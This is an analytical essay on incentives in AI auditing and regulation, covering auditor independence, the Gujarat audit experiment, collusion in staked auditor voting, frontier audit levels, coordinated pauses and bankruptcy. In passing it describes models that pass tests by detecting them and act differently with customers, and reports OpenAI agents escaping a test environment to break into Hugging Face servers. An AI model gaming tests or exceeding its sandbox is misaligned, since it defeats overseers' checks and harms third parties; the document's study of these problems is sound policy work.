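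Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on 500 invented catalogues of posts, each with a limit of 0.20. Under the original metric, the most profitable strategy was always to recommend only harmful content. Under the repaired one, harmful content averaged 11.6 percent. A less strict repair, which gave each version its group's average score instead of the highest, let through 26.6 percent.

These catalogues were built so that every harmful post had a version the classifier missed, which makes the original metric look as bad as possible. The guarantee also depends on the regulator grouping posts correctly. If the classifier misses every version of some type of harm, and its highest score for that type is 0.05, the formula allows harmful exposure of up to 400 percent, so it sets no limit. If the regulator wrongly labels even one harmful post as safe, the platform can recommend that post to everyone.

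An auditor could apply the same idea to chatbots by asking for dangerous instructions in 20 different wordings and scoring the model by its worst answer. Training the model to refuse only one familiar wording would then not help the developer.

### What privacy protection reveals to the developer

Auditors may have to protect the privacy of the people whose data they examine. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can infer much about any individual. The noise limits the total accuracy, which the auditor has to divide among the statistics. A developer that knows how the auditor divides it can tell where its failures are least likely to show.

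*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that puts its safety effort where the auditor can see the results. In the paper's example, a system does equal harm to three groups, but the regulator considers harm to the first group three times as important. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces harm in each group from 1 to 0.84. If the auditor gives the first group 60 percent of its follow-up work and 80 percent of the accuracy, the developer reduces harm to 0.69 in that group but only to 0.95 in each of the other two.

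Total harm falls by about 5 percent under the regulator's weights, but it rises by about 3 percent when harm to each group counts equally, and the two neglected groups are clearly worse off. The weights therefore determine whom the developer protects.

An auditor can do better by predicting the developer's response. In simulations where the groups differed in importance, this reduced harm, weighted by how poorly the auditor could observe it, by 13 to 20 percent more than dividing attention by importance alone. At the tightest privacy limit, all the methods did about equally well. Nobody has yet shown that real developers respond to noise in this way, and Burnat and Davidson present privacy-protected audits of AI as a possibility, not current practice.

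### What remains after a known test

In the six-year simulation, the company that exaggerated only between audits had the same audit record as an honest one. A regulator that removed every company with a bad record would keep both. Similarly, a model that detects a test may behave differently during it than with customers.

Removing models that fail a test creates a selection effect. Suppose 100 models are on the market, 60 safe and 40 unsafe. All the safe models pass a well-known test. Ten unsafe ones also pass, because they were lucky, were trained on the questions or behave well only when tested. Removing the 30 that fail reduces the unsafe share of the market from 40 to 14 percent, but every remaining unsafe model can pass the test. Repeating it would catch some of the lucky ones and few of the others, and nobody could tell from the remaining models' perfect pass rate how many are unsafe.

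Letting developers retrain and resubmit failed models can undo some of the gain. Suppose they retrain the 30 failed models, making half of them safe and only teaching the other half to pass. All 100 models now pass, and 25 percent are unsafe. The regulator would have done better to keep the 30 off the market, unless it could tell the two kinds of retraining apart. If teaching a model to pass is cheaper than making it safe, developers may only teach more than half of the failed models to pass.

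New questions would expose models that had memorised the old ones, but not a model that can tell any test from ordinary use. To catch such a model, the auditor needs evidence from ordinary use, such as incident reports and samples of real conversations. The auditor can also keep a second test secret. A model that does far better on the public test than on the secret one has probably learned the public test. The secret test will also become less useful over time, because each time the regulator uses it to remove a model, developers learn a little more about what it measures.

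## Who keeps the auditors honest?

In the inspection game, catching a violation was worth $2 million to the auditor. If Alder chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may instead lose a client by catching one. Suppose the contract earns the auditor $200,000 a year and would normally last another five years, so failing Alder costs it $1 million. Suppose also that a false pass has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $5 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is then $500,000, so the auditor does better by passing Alder unless the chance of exposure is above 20 percent.

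Most auditors could favor a client without lying outright. They can test fewer things, accept a weak explanation or give the client the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

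### Shopping for a grade

Published grades can be too high even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Alder's model deserves a safety score of 70, the pass mark is 75, and auditors' measurements have a standard error of 5 points. A single auditor would pass the model 16 percent of the time. If Alder can hire several auditors and publish only the best report, its chance of passing rises to 40 percent with three auditors and 58 percent with five. The bias comes from choosing which result to publish, as with private variants on a leaderboard.

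Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed the theory for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Shopping for ratings helps issuers when raters disagree, which they do more often about complicated products. If the standard error were 2.5 points instead of 5, Alder would have only a 7 percent chance of a pass with three auditors. Skreta and Veldkamp also concluded that more competition among rating agencies would worsen the bias.

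AI audits look vulnerable to bias because experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Requiring developers to register every audit before it starts and publish the result would remove most of this bias, but a developer could still pick an auditor whose honest methods happen to be lenient.

### Two failures in finance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that point to the agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same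 companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Andersen had billions of dollars in annual revenue, so protecting one client was not worth the risk to the firm, but it may have seemed worth it to the partners whose careers depended on Enron. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had nearly disappeared.

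The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. That act and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also limited the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which makes an agency's fee depend less on giving the grade the bank wants.

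Companies kept the right to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire environmental auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

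Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half the plants to it at random, for two years:

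1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but got no warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

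The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

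"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, when 59 percent did. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

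Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell most, while the change in air pollution could have been chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings count for less.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

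The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks all started together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Bonus pay for accurate auditors started a year later, and reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at that point, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But it started at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

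Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors could skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them. And without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

Copying this system for AI would be difficult. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, hundreds of plants and an agreed way to measure dust. AI has a handful of leading developers, so even a randomly assigned auditor would expect to audit the same client again soon. A back-check would also need a second team with the same access to the developer's secrets. Central payment seems the easiest part to copy, for example through a levy on developers.

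### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more competitive system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would reward regulators for finding better and cheaper ways to test models, which a government agency with fixed budgets and salaries might never find.

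But regulators could also compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that fell short. This is less work than testing every model, but the government still needs officials who can recognise an unsafe one.

How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies and regulators that copy whichever strategies are most successful. In the model, paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can easily backfire because, as in the inspection game, effective checks leave few violations to catch. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which means paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

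Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $300,000 a year, and developers break the rules whenever their regulator skips it. If the government pays only for violations caught, a thorough regulator deters its developers, catches nobody and loses $300,000. Now suppose the government pays $500,000 a year but withholds the money if it discovers a missed violation. Thorough testing then earns the regulator $200,000. If the government discovers 70 percent of missed violations, skipping the tests earns only $150,000 on average, so the regulator does them. If the government discovers only 50 percent, skipping the tests earns $250,000 on average, which is more than the regulator earns by testing.

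Paying regulators to be vigilant therefore works in this example only if the government finds more than 60 percent of what they miss. A larger payment would lower that threshold. Fees from developers would raise it if lenient regulators attracted more clients.

### Staking and slashing

Another approach has auditors check one another, without a government. Each auditor deposits a stake and loses part of it for voting against the majority, a penalty called slashing. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for "skills", the packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe. Votes are weighted in proportion to each auditor's reputation, and a skill needs 60 percent of the weighted vote to pass.

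Suppose the basic reward is $10 and all five auditors have the highest reputation. An auditor who votes with the majority earns $10 (less a small fee), and one who votes against it loses $20. If a developer tries to bribe one auditor to approve a malicious skill, and the other four are honest, the bribe would have to exceed $30 to make up for the $20 loss and the missed $10 reward. Even then, one vote couldn't get the skill approved.

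Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the only equilibrium, but they assume that most of the voting power is honest and that a developer would never offer a bribe larger than the penalty. Without the first assumption, the incentives can reverse. If an auditor expects the other four to approve a malicious skill, the auditor earns $10 by approving it too and loses $20 by objecting. All five approving it is therefore also an equilibrium, even without a bribe.

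The developer may even be able to get this result for free, using a trick that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015. The developer would promise $31 to any auditor who votes to approve the skill and ends up in the minority. If the majority rejects the skill, an auditor who approves it earns $31 minus the $20 penalty, or $11, which is more than the $10 for rejecting it. If the majority approves, approving earns $10 and rejecting loses $20. So approving is better whatever the others do. If all five auditors see this, they all approve the skill, and the developer pays nothing because nobody is in the minority.

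The system mainly deals with this by punishing auditors later. If someone proves that an approved skill was malicious, each auditor who approved it loses $20, and those who voted against it share 40 percent of that money. Suppose three auditors approved the skill and two objected. The three lose $60 in total, so each objector gets $12, which is less than the $20 each objector lost when the skill was approved. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that honest objectors may not get all their money back, though they also gain reputation.

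In simulations with 20 auditors, the system withstood collusion by up to 40 percent of them. Shen and colleagues didn't test a colluding majority. The penalty also depends on the auditor's reward, not on what the attacker could gain. A developer who expects to steal $1 million through a malicious skill could afford to pay each auditor far more than $20.

Even without collusion, paying auditors to agree discourages them from finding what everyone else has missed. An auditor with an unusually good test will sometimes be right when the majority is wrong, and will lose money until someone proves the auditor right. Gujarat's accuracy pay avoided this problem by comparing auditors' results with a separate measurement instead of with one another's.

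### Audits of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information. Developers who give assessors more access do so through private contracts, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell the public how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation.

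Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. This is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now even a very good audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

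To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, which would gain business if governments followed this advice but would also come under supervision.

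Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits from 2028 for developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have similar laws without this requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. These rules are sensible, but they would not change the calculation at the start of this section. That auditor wanted to keep the contract and received no bonus for passing Alder. Under the Illinois rules, a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

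The Illinois audit rules are in some ways weaker than the old ones in Gujarat, which at least made plants change auditors after three years. The Illinois rules don't set a minimum fee or require anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. Auditors must have relevant expertise and disclose conflicts of interest, but they don't need a certificate from the state. The audit mainly checks whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote, so an undemanding framework makes the audit easier to pass.

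The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then redacts the report and publishes it, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. State officials receive the redacted version too.

In the voluntary *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

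### The OpenAI dismissals

The colleges in Gujarat could measure a chimney's smoke themselves, but an AI auditor often needs a company's employees to explain its records. The company decides which employees may talk to the auditor and what they may say.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was their technical contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

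According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The three researchers said they were given different reasons. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it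 within minutes. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they had never received a written explanation.

The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1, a news site reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators examined the three employees' phones and found that some of the employees had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to reporters. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages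 a basic security practice.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and the deleted messages can't show whether they did. METR, which might know more about its conversations with Korbak, declined to comment to reporters.

The firings could make audits less effective whoever is right. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell an auditor as little as possible, and the auditor may never learn what it missed. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

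OpenAI still gives outside evaluators access, although the researchers feared it might cut them off. On November 16 it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Future agreements could state what employees may tell the auditor, and let the auditor report publicly if the company dismisses or reassigns the auditor's contacts during an audit.

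## Does the market drive out unsafe models and developers?

A hospital choosing a diagnostic model knows little more about it than its price, its advertised test results and how well it seems to work. If customers could tell how safe a model was, auditors would matter much less, because unsafe developers would lose their buyers.

### When buyers cannot observe safety

Suppose a careful developer spends $90,000 on each yearly licence it sells, and a careless one spends $40,000. A hospital would pay up to $110,000 for a careful developer's model and $60,000 for a careless developer's, but it can't tell them apart. If half the models come from careful developers, a licence is worth $85,000 on average, so no hospital pays more than that. Careful developers would lose $5,000 on every sale, so they leave. Hospitals then know that only careless developers remain, and the price falls to $60,000.

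George Akerlof described this kind of adverse selection in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. In the hospital example, careful developers stay only if at least 60 percent of the models are careful, so a few careless newcomers could drive them out.

Repeat business can reverse the result, as Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Suppose hospitals renew every year and never return to a developer that turns out to be careless. Secretly skipping the safety work saves $50,000 per licence, but only once. A careful developer that charges $95,000 makes a profit of $5,000 a year, which is worth $50,000 today at 10 percent interest, so any higher price gives it a reason to stay careful. Hospitals should distrust a lower price, because the developer would gain more by skipping the safety work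 than it would lose in future profit.

This works only if hospitals find out quickly. If they take four years to notice, the price has to be about $113,000, which is more than a careful model is worth to them. As with audits, a developer that may not survive is harder to deter. If it has an even chance of surviving each following year, the price would have to be $150,000, even if hospitals noticed within a year. Repeat business should therefore work well against faults that users notice at once, such as rude answers, but poorly against a fault that appears once in a million conversations.

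A developer's staff can often see more than its customers can. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after losing candidates. Hiring could plausibly reward safety in this way, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company.

Neither model deals with harm to people who aren't customers. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't bought anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Suppose a further safety measure costs $10,000 per licence and prevents $2,000 of expected harm to the hospital and $30,000 to other people. Even a fully informed hospital would pay only $2,000 for it, so no developer can profit by adding it.

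### Should one company shut down?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want a leading developer to close voluntarily and announce that its product is too dangerous to build. Giving up a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to dismiss as publicity, so governments might take the danger more seriously. It would also take away part of the excuse of rivals that say they would slow down if others did.

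The usual objection to a careful AI developer closing is that a less careful one would take its place. Suppose Alder and Birch each serve half the market. Alder's models carry a 1 percent yearly risk of a serious accident and Birch's carry 3 percent, for a total of about 4 percent. If Alder closes and Birch takes over all its customers, Birch's risk might double to 6 percent. If Alder's announcement led to rules that halved Birch's risk, the total would fall from 6 percent to 3. Closing would therefore lower the expected risk only if the chance of such rules were more than two-thirds.

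Voluntary exit tends to remove the developers that worry most about safety, much as sellers of good used cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. Rivals could also hire the staff of a company that quits, and the public might conclude that the company quit only because it was losing the race.

Advocates reply that the company's safety research isn't reducing the danger enough to justify staying, that much of this research doesn't require building new frontier models, and that some of its staff would refuse to do the same work elsewhere. A milder option is to stop training more capable models but keep selling the existing ones. Alder's customers would then leave gradually, giving it time to see whether other developers followed. The signal would be weaker, because Alder would be giving up less.

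In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Without a stated test for that, outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to its word. Short pauses are easier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused one type of training and work on its next model after the Hugging Face break-in.

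### Pausing together

A pause costs each developer less if its rivals pause too. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
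3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes work once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor that every developer signs a contract with, or a law. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor especially promising and think the law should eventually require pauses.

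Developers have a reason to break an agreement to pause, whatever form it takes. Suppose there are five developers, and each makes $4 billion a year if all race and $7 billion if all pause, after subtracting the accident costs it would have to pay. If four pause and one continues, the four get $5 billion each and the fifth gets $10 billion. A developer that pauses alone gets $1 billion. All five prefer a general pause to a race, but each would gain $3 billion by being the only one to break it. A fine of more than $3 billion would remove that incentive, while a developer could pay a smaller fine and still come out ahead. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue for this reason.

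Developers could also abuse the trigger for a pause. A developer that has fallen behind may want a pause to catch up, and the leader may fake a dangerous result to hold back its rivals. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make both kinds of abuse harder.

No developer wants to be the first to sign if signing means pausing alone. An assurance contract solves this by binding nobody until enough parties have signed. If the contract needs all five signatures, signing is safe, and any developer that refuses gets $4 billion instead of $7 billion. But a developer that expects to win the race, and values the race at $8 billion, can block the pause for everyone. If four signatures are enough, one developer can't block the pause, but then every developer would rather be the one that stays out and earns $10 billion.

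Treaties have the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has not taken effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by only 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of consumption, and took effect in 1989. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive.

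Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that a pause is as difficult as people assume, since the heads of four leading AI companies all say AI poses a huge risk and could simply talk to one another. A partial test came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run three rival companies, expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also expected research to continue while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. Supporting a slowdown on social media required little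 of the executives and didn't bind them to the same kind of pause.

### Would a pause be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic violations. An existing law protects some joint research but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending that law to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

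An assurance contract may be especially risky because it is a written agreement in which each company's promise depends on its rivals' promises. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could instead make independent commitments or sign separate contracts with an auditor. They also advise against retaliating against developers that stay out, and following that advice would make it hard to copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

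Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

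US antitrust guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the guidance doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because five developers that agreed to stop improving their products could save money and keep out newcomers even if the pause did nothing for safety. A law that imposed the pause would avoid the need for a private agreement, and in his November essay Amodei calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI development. But the companies would lobby over the terms of any such law.

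### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no new legal requirements. The chemical industry has a longer record with such promises.

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals. When Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and at first no outsiders checked whether companies followed them. King and Lenox found that dirtier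 companies were more likely to join, and that members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. This is another case of adverse selection, because the companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain from the label.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme, but reduced accidents by more than half. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies might keep voluntary promises about failures that embarrass them and neglect harm that is hard to trace. The chemical association later made outside certification a condition of membership.

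After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute's ratings affect insurance premiums, and a government regulator can shut down a plant that ignores its advice. The AI accord has less power because neither insurers nor a regulator back it.

### A company fails and its service continues

Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, estimating both its assets and its debts at $50 million to $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Besides the lawsuits,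 the company had high costs and had lost its core team, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that the market punished an unsafe product.

The service's two founders left before it collapsed. Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

Bankruptcy also limits how far lawsuits can deter a company. Suppose a developer with $75 million in assets has a 10 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and could remove the risk for $10 million. The precaution would prevent $50 million of harm on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $75 million, so its expected loss is only $7.5 million, and it skips the precaution. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

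Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the winning bidder for Character.AI, plans to keep the platform running. About 12 million people use it each month, for an average of two hours a day, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). A coalition of US states complained that the bidder was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder, that its owners are secret, and that the contract doesn't require it to honour the old privacy promises. If the court approves the sale, it should close around the end of December.

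US law lets a bankrupt company sell assets free of old debts and claims under certain conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. Selling them this way raises the price, which helps creditors, and spares users from losing the service. But it could leave the same chatbots running under an owner that doesn't have to pay for the harm they did before the sale. The new owner would still be liable for any harm it caused itself.

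### Too big to fail

Character.AI's closure would have hurt few people besides its users, staff and creditors, but the collapse of a developer whose models run hospital records and bank payments could hurt many others. Suppose that collapse would cost the country $100 billion and a rescue would cost $20 billion. The government can announce that it will never pay for a rescue, but once the company is failing, a rescue is cheaper than a collapse. Investors know this, so they ignore the announcement.

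The developer can then gamble with public money. A project with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $15 billion loses $2.5 billion on average. If the government covers any loss, the same project earns the developer $5 billion on average.

In September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The resulting panic was so severe that a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The question of whether the government should rescue failing companies came up for AI in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government backstop for AI investment and then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout because other companies would replace any that failed.

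Investors have more reason to believe the government would let a developer fail if customers can switch easily and the other developers are still in business. Companies that share lenders and chip suppliers could all get into trouble at once. Since the financial crisis, large US banks have had to write "living wills", plans for closing down without causing a panic. A similar plan for an AI developer could include a tested way to move customers to another model and enough money to keep the service running meanwhile. If this cut the cost of a collapse from $100 billion to $10 billion, the government would no longer prefer the $20 billion rescue, and its threat would be believable. The government could also remove an unsafe developer more easily.

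### When users want to keep a model

Customers don't always want the safer product. An update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o especially warm and flattering, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). Many users loved the change, but OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, some involving people who had talked to the model at length about suicide.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied nearly 1,500 posts from the first campaign to save GPT-4o, in August 2025. More than a fifth called the model a companion, the National Herald reported. Many also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were twice as likely to appeal to rights, consent or autonomy.

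When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, it gave no warning and reversed the decision within five days. In January 2026, it gave two weeks' notice and kept to its decision. By then, it had also added a friendly style and adjustable warmth to newer models, which gave users part of what they wanted. Clubic points out that the 0.1 percent of users who still chose GPT-4o each day could amount to 800,000 people.

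The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The October proposal is to publish only the model's weights, not its training data or methods. 量子位 quotes the proposal's author as complaining that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to keep running but too valuable to release.

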